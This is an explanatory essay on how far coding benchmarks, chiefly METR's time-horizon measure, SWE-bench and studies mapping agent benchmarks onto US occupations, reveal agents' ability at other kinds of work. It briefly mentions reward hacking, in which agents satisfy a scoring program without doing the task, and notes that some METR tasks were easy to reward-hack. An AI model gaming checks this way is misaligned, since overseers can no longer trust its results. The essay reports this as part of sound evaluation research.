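# What coding benchmarks can and cannot show about AI agents in other kinds of work

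## How coding benchmarks measure autonomous work

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The newer ones test AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line and a file editor, so they can take many steps towards a goal without a person's help. The best-known estimates of how much work these agents can do unaided come from software tasks, especially from a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. METR measures an agent's ability in human working time. Roughly, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours has a "time horizon" of two hours.

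Readers apply METR's chart to much more than software. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it with the stated or implied message that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported very fast progress but cautioned that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link to real-world impact was unclear. How much a coding result shows about other work depends partly on how people build the coding measures.

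### A task from SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a standard coding benchmark. Its makers took real problems from large open-source projects such as Django, a framework for building websites, and kept the ones that were clearly specified and that a program could check, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the chart.

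Suppose a Django user reports that a sign-up form accepts usernames ending in an invisible line break. The agent receives the report and a copy of Django's code from before anyone fixed the bug. It searches the files, finds the rule that decides which usernames are valid, edits it, and perhaps runs some code to see whether the edit works. When the agent stops, a program runs tests on the edited code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass only if the bug is fixed. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches edits that fix one bug but cause another. If every test passes, the attempt counts as a success.

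In automatic scoring, a program judges the output, so no person has to read it. This is quick and produces the same score every time, but it limits what a task can include. A clumsy fix that the project's maintainers would reject scores the same as an elegant one if both pass the tests, and the agent never has to decide whether the bug is worth fixing.

### Why software became the standard test

An agent can do an entire programming task inside a computer, so a tester can copy the working environment many times, run the attempts in parallel and wipe everything afterwards. According to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs. These would take about a day if nothing broke, but things do break, and in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks. Scoring takes almost no work once somebody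 has written the tests, whereas a lawyer would have to read every one of a thousand legal memos to score them.

The expense comes earlier, in building the benchmark. In a later note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, calls both writing tasks and timing humans on them very expensive. The team did only as much work as it needed to establish a solid result.

METR also chose software because it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. One of its concerns is that agents might speed up AI research, much of which consists of programming. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a reanalysis of METR's results, describes the tasks in the original suite as a selection meant to indicate whether agents could assist in AI research, so the suite was not a sample of office work, or even of all programming.

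In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times and strengthen whatever led to a good result, so a task with an automatic check is as useful for training as for testing. Kwa concludes that, because AI companies already train heavily on gradable tasks, a benchmark maker who wants gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance must in effect build more realistic training settings than the companies have.

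### How METR computes a time horizon

Ordinary benchmark scores can rank models, but they don't show how much better one model is than another. If one model scores 60% and another 50%, the extra tasks may have been slightly harder or enormously harder. Once models approach 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them. Kwa and colleagues wanted a unit that would work equally well for GPT-2 and for the agents of 2025, so they chose the time a person takes to complete a task. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a line of working code. They justified the choice partly by observing that agents fail more from trouble carrying out a long series of steps than from lacking the skill for any single step.

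**The tasks.** The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model has to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, from 1 minute to 30 hours long.
- RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering, supplied 7 difficult machine-learning problems of 8 hours each.

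Within this range, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, after inferring the rules from examples, took 56 minutes. One 8-hour task was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour. The very short tasks are included so that early models, which could do nothing longer, have a measurable horizon.

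METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, and timed them on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. METR used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. It discarded failed attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks with no human time available, researchers estimated one.

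METR runs each agent on each task several times because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. METR records every result as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the agent succeeds by reaching a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, that threshold is the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

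**The curve.** For every agent METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. Success falls as human time rises, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human task length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the slope. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the difference in the inner brackets is zero and the formula gives 50%, which is why h is the horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β), so the larger β is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

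For an agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, a 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon. The exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted rate is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings. Since 2^2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 120 minutes divided by 5, or roughly 24 minutes.

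The example is close to what METR found in its 2025 paper, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. In this formula, that corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7.

All of this assumes that the time a task takes a human indicates how hard it is for a machine. Within METR's suite this works well: human time, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also treats human time as a good overall signal of difficulty, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The reanalysis classes the method as a form of item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, in which a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between their ability and the question's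 difficulty. Conventional tests estimate each question's difficulty from the answers, whereas METR uses the time humans take, so its results are in minutes and hours.

Even in programming, the time a task takes a human may not predict whether a model can do it. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of some 1,400 freelance software jobs, each listed with the price a client paid. Price should reflect an engineer's hours at least loosely, but Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and he does not know why.

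### What the number does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's agents are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they can do, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can't safely be given every task shorter than two hours. The agent in the example above fails almost a quarter of the time on half-hour tasks, and Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed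 results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore combines tasks the agent reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails, and the horizon doesn't show which are which.

When METR measures the length of a task, it counts only work that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

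A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio of nearly eleven implies a slope of only about 0.4. With those values, the formula gives a 79% success rate on half-hour tasks, hardly more than the 77% for the two-hour agent in the worked example, so the model's advantage is almost entirely on long tasks.

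Some of this may come from how the curve is fitted. The curve has only two parameters, so its two ends cannot change shape independently. Kwa explains that better results on the hardest tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon. The 80% figure can therefore fall without the model becoming less reliable on short tasks.

### Longer tasks and wider intervals

Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best models at each date had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2025, this growth had made the horizon harder to measure. A horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, but METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less.

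In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had errors in their scoring programs. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. METR also switched to different software for running agents, which had a relatively small effect. The re-estimated horizons, in minutes with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

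| Model | March 2025 suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older model's horizon fell by about a third and GPT-5's rose by more than half, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. For the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but only because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The models themselves had not changed, and METR thinks it likely that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The revision was in effect a small test of whether results carry over to different tasks,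 and the result is sobering. METR replaced and added tasks within the same field and used the same method, yet the measured doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

METR computes its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from the data thousands of times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The intervals account for the chance involved in picking these software tasks over similar ones, but not for how an agent would do on kinds of work missing from the suite.

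By the spring of 2026 the leading models were close to the top of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by early March she already thought that was much too low. She does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Its author, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added a warning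 to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR released its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models that bear on the acceleration of AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some requiring judgement, where the models did worse than on coding.

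For the new horizons, Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information, a technology news outlet: recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are a news site's repetition of another outlet's reading, so they deserve less weight than METR's own tables, and "about a working week" is best taken as an order of magnitude. The doubling time is at least plausible. It comes to about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated in January for shorter and longer stretches of recent history. (Press reports, Faisal's included, often say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The figure in the 2025 paper was seven.)

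### The dispute over the baseliners

Witkin argues that the tasks behind METR's chart are contrived, and he credits METR with admitting this: every task can be scored automatically, none requires the agent to deal with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. His more original criticism is that the human times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and that METR has been less open about this than about the artificial tasks. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

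The facts about the sample lend him some support. The tasks that people attempted had an average of only three to four successful attempts each, the people had a narrow range of elite educations, and about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed and were left out of the averages. Kwa concedes several of these points and estimates how much some of them matter. He says that top engineers at AI companies would have been faster. Counting a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would lengthen the measured times, and using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%. The choice of people can matter far more than these adjustments. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors who did not know the code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained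 it.

Different errors in the human times affect different conclusions. If METR's baseliners uniformly took twice as long as a more representative group, every human time would be double what it should be, and so would every model's horizon. The line on the chart would be higher but just as steep, because the horizons would still double at the same rate, and the ranking of the models would not change.

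The error affects the estimated growth rate only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Kwa replies that even such an error would make little difference, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the lengths of the longest tasks are overstated by a factor of three relative to the shortest, with the error growing evenly in between. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about an eighth of a factor of 10,000, so the estimated doubling time would be off by about an eighth. The team also added random noise to the human times in a sensitivity analysis, and the results barely changed.

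Kwa therefore stands by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the extrapolation that it will reach one working month, or 167 hours, around 2030. He does not defend the exact horizon of any one model, and says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The defence is weaker for recent years. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no measured human time, and the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks. If METR's guesses for them are twice as long as the true times, the newest models' horizons appear one doubling too long. At a doubling every 131 days, that adds more than four months of apparent progress. An error of that size could look like an acceleration in a one-year trend, though it would barely affect a seven-year one.

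Witkin is right that the hours on the vertical axis depend heavily on how the human times were measured, and they do not represent hours of ordinary employment. However, models released years apart attempted the same tasks, and the later ones completed many that the earlier ones had failed. No plausible correction to the human times would change that result, so Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to name anything of substance that the benchmark shows. His objection that the tasks are artificial is separate, because better timing data would not address it.

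### Ranking, rate and level

Coding results might carry over to other work in three ways. The ranking of models carries over if models that are better at coding are also better at, say, bookkeeping. The rate of progress carries over if time horizons double as often in bookkeeping as in coding. The level of ability carries over if an agent with a two-hour time horizon in coding also has a two-hour horizon in bookkeeping.

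Agents' ranking and rate of improvement could be the same in coding and another field even if their level of ability were very different. For example, if horizons in bookkeeping were always one thirty-second of those in coding, a two-hour coding agent could manage bookkeeping tasks of just under four minutes. With horizons doubling every four months, bookkeeping would trail coding by five doublings, or twenty months. If the two rates differed even slightly, this delay would change over time.

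Ranking looks like the least demanding of the three, but the order of the top models still depends on the field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for particular fields. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. These differences are too small to affect a comparison of either model with GPT-4, but they matter to a buyer choosing between the two.

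The rate of progress is harder to pin down, since two coding benchmarks can give different figures. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for the models of 2024. They suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Those estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, so they may understate the times for easy tasks most of all. That would make the weaker, earlier models look worse than they were and later progress look faster. There is a more basic doubt about whether such rates apply outside coding. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and where companies have concentrated their training. Epoch's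 researchers caution that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

METR does not expect the time horizons measured on coding tasks to apply to other kinds of work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even if an agent's coding performance carried over perfectly to another occupation, the agent might not be able to do the job, because a job is more than a set of separate tasks with clear instructions. METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. An eight-hour horizon is also closer to what a new hire or outside contractor can do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee can. Timothy Lee adds that in real workplaces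 it may be unclear what needs doing, and people can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

Kwa warns against treating a doubled horizon as doubled automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Converting a horizon into hours saved would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output, which METR's tasks don't measure. He also asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do that person's job with no supervision at all. Kwa says this question has no right answer because none of METR's tasks involve the agent interacting back and forth with a human.

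## How much of the economy's work the benchmarks sample

METR's suite is one of dozens of benchmarks for agents, and some of the others test web browsing, office software or scientific work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of people's work these benchmarks sample together. The researchers matched the 72,342 tasks in 43 of the benchmarks to O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and activities. The version they used covers 1,016 occupations. They included a benchmark if it had the agent act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and if at least some of its tasks corresponded to real work.

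### Matching test tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 read the written instructions for each task and pick every category that applied from two O\*NET lists. One list contains 23 job families, such as Legal or Management, which branch into occupations and then into individual duties. The other contains 41 work activities that occur across occupations, such as "getting information" or "working with computers". The paper calls these activities skills. Because a task can fit several categories, checking how a company has categorized its expenses can count towards business and finance and also towards office support.

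To save money, the team labeled only some of the tasks. It drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. ColBench contributed 860 of its 20,020 tasks, and SWE-bench contributed 300 of its 2,294. The totals for each field therefore depend more on which benchmarks the team chose than on how many tasks those benchmarks contain.

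The paper gives two different descriptions of how people checked the labels. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of about 91% on fields and 89% on activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 92% and 93% of the time. Either way, the labels look right about nine times in ten. However, the reviewers were judging labels GPT-5 had already assigned, and agreeing with a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

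Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because someone has to program it. A labeller that usually assigns such tasks to computing will make the benchmarks look more concentrated on software than they are.

### Test tasks, workers and pay

The labels are still spread very unevenly. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the numbers behind the paper's main chart for three large fields. The last column shows the number of workers per label.

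| Field | Task labels | US workers | Total yearly pay | Workers per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | about 600 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | about 5,700 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | about 16,000 |

Management has more than twice the total pay of computing but less than a tenth of the labels. Physical work can't explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues classify 88% of managers' tasks as digital. They also classify 70% of legal work and 71% of architecture and engineering as digital, but legal work received 0.3% of the labels (fewer than 60), and architecture and engineering received 0.7%.

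The paper reports 676 management labels out of 19,179 and gives the share as 1.4%, but those counts give 3.5%. Either share is small. Office and administrative support has about 17% of the labels, if 19,179 is the right total, and 12% of the country's workers, so it is thinly covered only in comparison with computing.

Some of computing's lead may also come from how the tasks were labelled. The eight benchmarks that the paper classes as software engineering supplied 2,572 of the sampled tasks, about a quarter. The paper's formula counts a task only once towards any field, so most of the 8,622 computing labels must belong to tasks from other benchmarks, such as those for web browsing and science. Some of those tasks involve programming, but GPT-5 may have labelled others as computing just because they are done on a computer.

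The number most often quoted from the study is 7.6%, which the paper defines as the share of total US employment in the computer and mathematical job family. It doesn't measure the share of benchmark tasks that involve programming or the share of the economy that the benchmarks reach. The headline of The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* describes the benchmarks as "ignoring 92% of the US labor market", although more than half of the labels are outside computing. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the researchers' project page, is closer to the paper in stating that 92.4% of employment lies outside the field on which benchmarks concentrate.

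Even as a share of workers, 7.6% looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) counts 5,192,890 people in computer and mathematical occupations in May 2024, or 3.4% of 154,187,380 employees. The Bureau leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers, but including them would mainly enlarge the total, so their omission can't explain the gap. For 5.2 million workers to be 7.6%, the total would have to be about 68 million. Perhaps the researchers divided by digital work alone, which they also estimate, but the paper describes the denominator as total employment.

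The size of that digital base depends on how researchers define computer work. Wang and colleagues find that 5,806 O\*NET tasks in 743 occupations involve a computer. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, filtered the database for tasks done on a computer and kept 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

### What coverage means

Wang and colleagues also calculate the share of O\*NET's fields and activities that each benchmark covers. SWE-bench covers 13.0% of the fields and 17.1% of the activities. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, covers the most of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the activities, though it has only 220 tasks. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the activities.

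Those percentages match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. A family apparently counts as covered if even one task falls within it, however many occupations it contains. One contract question could therefore be enough for all legal work to count as covered. If that reading is right, the other ten job families have no tasks in any of the 43 benchmarks.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches a lower figure with a different method. It assigns 452 public benchmarks, many of them ordinary question-and-answer tests, to the same 41 activities and finds that 24 of the activities have some coverage. The other 17 are physical and managerial. One of the 24, "assisting and caring for others", has 21 benchmarks, but many of these are editions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that a model can do well on without assisting anyone.

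Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task can belong to a field and still leave out most of what makes the work difficult. They find that 27% of the tasks require only one activity, while about a third require four or more. The position paper *Keep Agent Benchmarks Honest About Work* proposes that benchmark makers report the work activity and setting they are evaluating and score the product that work is supposed to yield.

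The benchmarks concentrate on a few activities, just as they concentrate on a few fields. "Working with computers" has 6,840 labels, according to The Decoder's reading of the paper's chart, while "guiding and motivating subordinates" has none. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks.

The paper also says that the two most tested activities, getting information and working with computers, account for less than 5% of employment, though its own figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. The researchers weighted each occupation's workers by how important O\*NET rates each activity for that occupation, then divided the total among 41 activities. If all the activities were equally important, any two would account for 4.9%. The figure is therefore low because work consists of many activities, and it doesn't mean that only one worker in twenty uses a computer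 or looks things up. The label counts are the evidence that the benchmarks' sample is skewed.

### How complicated a task agents can finish

For the work that benchmarks include, Wang and colleagues propose a measure of autonomy. They start from logs of agents' individual clicks and commands. Using a method from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, they group these actions into steps that each have a purpose, and the steps into larger tasks. For example, changing the title fonts and switching the colour theme are two steps in editing a presentation's layout. A task's complexity is the number of its smallest steps. Opening a particular page of an online dictionary has a complexity of 1, creating and checking a tax form with calculated credits has a complexity of 12, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm has a complexity of 14.

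An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which its success rate still reaches a chosen threshold:

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

Here SR(k) is the share of tasks with k steps that the agent completes, and H is the threshold. If an agent completes 90% of four-step tasks, 82% of five-step tasks and 60% of longer tasks, its autonomy is 5 at a threshold of 80%.

Even in software, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. For most fields other than computing, business and office work, the logs contained few or no tasks with more than six steps, so they can't be used to judge how agents would cope with complicated work there. Agents did better on self-contained work than on finding information or coordinating with others, and they had trouble with even simple tasks of the latter two kinds. They were more autonomous in design work than in software engineering.

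Unlike METR, Wang and colleagues avoid measuring tasks by how long they take people, because that time depends on the ability of the people as well as the difficulty of the task. They use steps from the agent's log instead, so an agent that gets lost and tries many things may make a simple task look complex. This could explain some of the fall in success. To test the scale, the team asked a language model which of two tasks at neighbouring levels was more complex, and its answer matched the scale in 82.6% of comparisons. The logs also mix many agents and models and date from early 2026 at the latest, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the success rates.

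### From 7% to 99%

A high score in a narrow field says very little by itself about work as a whole. Suppose that the tested field holds a share w of all work, and that agents succeed on a share s of the work in it and a share u of the work everywhere else. Their success over all work is then

S = w × s + (1 − w) × u

With w = 7.6% and s = 90%, the first term is 6.8%. The tests give no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so S could range from 6.8% to 99.2% (6.8% + 92.4%). With the 3.4% share from the official employment figures, the range is wider, from 3% to almost 100%.

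More coding tests would hardly narrow this range. If agents scored perfectly on them, the lower limit would rise from 6.8% to 7.6%, and the upper limit would rise by the same amount, to 100%. Tests drawn at random from all work would narrow the range far more. If agents succeeded on half of 200 such tasks, their estimated overall success rate would be between 43% and 57%, using the usual 95% margin of error.

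The calculation favors coding benchmarks because it treats a 90% score as the ability to do 90% of real computing work. SWE-bench covers only 7 of the 41 activities, and its tasks are not a random sample of programmers' work.

Without tests elsewhere, the only way to narrow the range is to assume something about u.

| Assumption about the untested 92.4% | Success over all work |
|---|---|
| Agents fail at all of it | 7% |
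| They succeed half as often as in the tested field | 48% |
| They do no better than in the tested field | 7% to 90% |
| They do exactly as well | 90% |
| They succeed at all of it | 99% |

People who share METR's chart as a forecast for all knowledge work assume that agents do office jobs, at least, almost exactly as well as they code. METR does not assume this, and Witkin in effect does not narrow the range of possibilities. The result for design tasks is a reason not to be certain that agents do no better at other work, though that assumption seems cautious because companies have trained them so heavily on code.

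Another common assumption is that AI agents improve in other fields as they did in coding, after a delay. This narrows the range of estimates for those fields only if someone knows how long the delay is, and measuring it requires tests in those fields.

### Exams written by a language model

Such tests are expensive when experts have to write them. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution working paper, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried having language models write and score them. They started with the 2,058 core tasks that O\*NET lists for 123 occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. For each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that a practical exam would need, and judged whether a candidate could take the exam remotely.

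The researchers kept tasks that needed only text and data, not tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. This left 149 tasks, or about 7%. The share was lowest in computing, at 3.9%, because so much of that work requires running programs.

A model then built each exam in six steps, writing an overview, instructions for the candidate, made-up materials such as a company's accounts, rules for submitting answers, an answer key, and a program to score the answers. It also checked its own work. The exam had to make sense and could not refer to invented websites or missing images, and the answer key had to earn full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. One of o3's rejected exams was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it asked candidates to report whether their own programs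 passed.

The method starts from a list of what people do at work and records why each task was left out, whereas most benchmark makers start with whatever is easy to test. It is also cheap to repeat when new models come out. *Self-building benchmarks* compares 13 models, and the best had median scores between 70 and 80 out of 100. The models released in 2024 averaged 40.5, and those the researchers count as 2025 releases averaged 66.5.

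Much of this apparently rapid progress may come from submitting valid answers more often. Answers had to follow a fixed format, and invalid submissions appear to have scored zero. The four 2024 models failed to submit valid answers about 35% of the time on average, compared with about 5% for the later models. Dividing each group's average score by its share of valid submissions gives roughly 62 and 70, which reduces the gain from 26 points to about 8. The correction is crude, since the models may have failed to submit on the harder exams, but it shows that a format rule can strongly affect a measured rate of progress.

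The level is even less certain. For 13 tasks, all three models managed to write a valid exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72 on Gemini's exams, 54 on its own and 26 on o3's, although they covered the same 13 tasks. The order of the models was steadier, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler found only limited signs that models do better on exams they wrote themselves. (The clearest case was o3, which scored 43 on its own exams, where the other two scored 26 and 21.)

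Scores for single tasks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Models averaged 98% on helping to develop an annual budget but 13% on calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses, and the researchers conclude that models handle concepts better than exact calculation. Yet models averaged 81% on calculating an online merchant's subtotals, taxes and shipping costs. The two calculations are so similar that the gap between their scores may come from the exams rather than the models' abilities.

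The limits of a text-only exam are clearest in management. Models averaged 80% on a task that O\*NET describes as evaluating financial staff and carrying out promotions and dismissals. An exam can test recommendations based on written performance records, but not the conversation with the person who is about to lose their job. Nobody has given these exams to human workers, so there is no way to tell whether 80% is good.

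Later projects have tried to recover some of what this method leaves out:

- *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives agents tools. A language model writes workplace requests from O\*NET tasks, together with a key listing the tool calls that a correct solution needs. In some versions it withholds an important detail, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. An answer key of this kind checks that the agent used the right tools with the right settings, which is not the same as judging the finished work.
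- *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) has workers evaluate the models' output, and adds a check on whether each prompt represents the O\*NET task behind it. Writing a user manual passes, because writing is the task. A prompt about physical care does not, because a model can only plan or describe it.

When a model replaces the workers as judge, the level of the scores may again be the weak point. The title of *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) at least suggests this. The paper audits language models that grade occupational tasks while posing as experienced workers.

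Even a flawless version of the Brookings exams would sample little of the economy. The three occupational groups include about 17% of American workers. If every task made up an equal share of the job, 7% of these workers' tasks would amount to just over 1% of all work.

### If ability is largely general

A lopsided sample can still be informative. Schools don't test pupils on everything they might have to learn, because pupils who do well in some subjects tend to do well in others. If most of the difference between AI models likewise comes from one general ability, a coding test measures that ability too, and it matters less that few people work in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful to the extent that this is true.

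Coding skill may also help with other work directly. An agent that can program can reconcile two sets of accounts by writing a script, even if nobody has trained it in bookkeeping. Wang and colleagues accept that better software engineering could speed up work in many fields, but add that general coding benchmarks miss much of what is specific to those fields.

A general ability would mainly justify using coding scores to rank models in other fields. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower in legal work than in coding, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, and a buyer could safely choose a legal assistant by its coding score. But a model that scored 90% in coding would score only 50% in legal work. If the same gap applied to all untested work, the formula would give 53% for the economy as a whole. Measuring the gap requires tests in each field, though a few dozen good tasks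 might be enough for a rough estimate.

The gap may also change over time. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence what developers train agents to do. If companies train mainly on code, coding scores can rise faster than general ability. Predictions based on how the two were related in older models will then overstate what newer models can do in other kinds of work.

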